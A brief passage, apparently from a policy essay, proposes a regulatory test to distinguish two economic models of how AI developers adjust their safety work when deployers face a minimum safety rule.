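The most direct test would be a new rule requiring deployers to meet a minimum level of safety slightly below what most of them already achieve. Laufer and colleagues' model predicts that developers might then cut their safety work, while Tsoy's predicts no change. A rule for hospitals alone would probably reveal little, because a developer that sells the same model to thousands of customers in other industries is unlikely to make it less safe in response to a rule that affects only a few of them. The test would work only if the rule covered a large share of a developer's customers or the developer made a separate model for the regulated industry.
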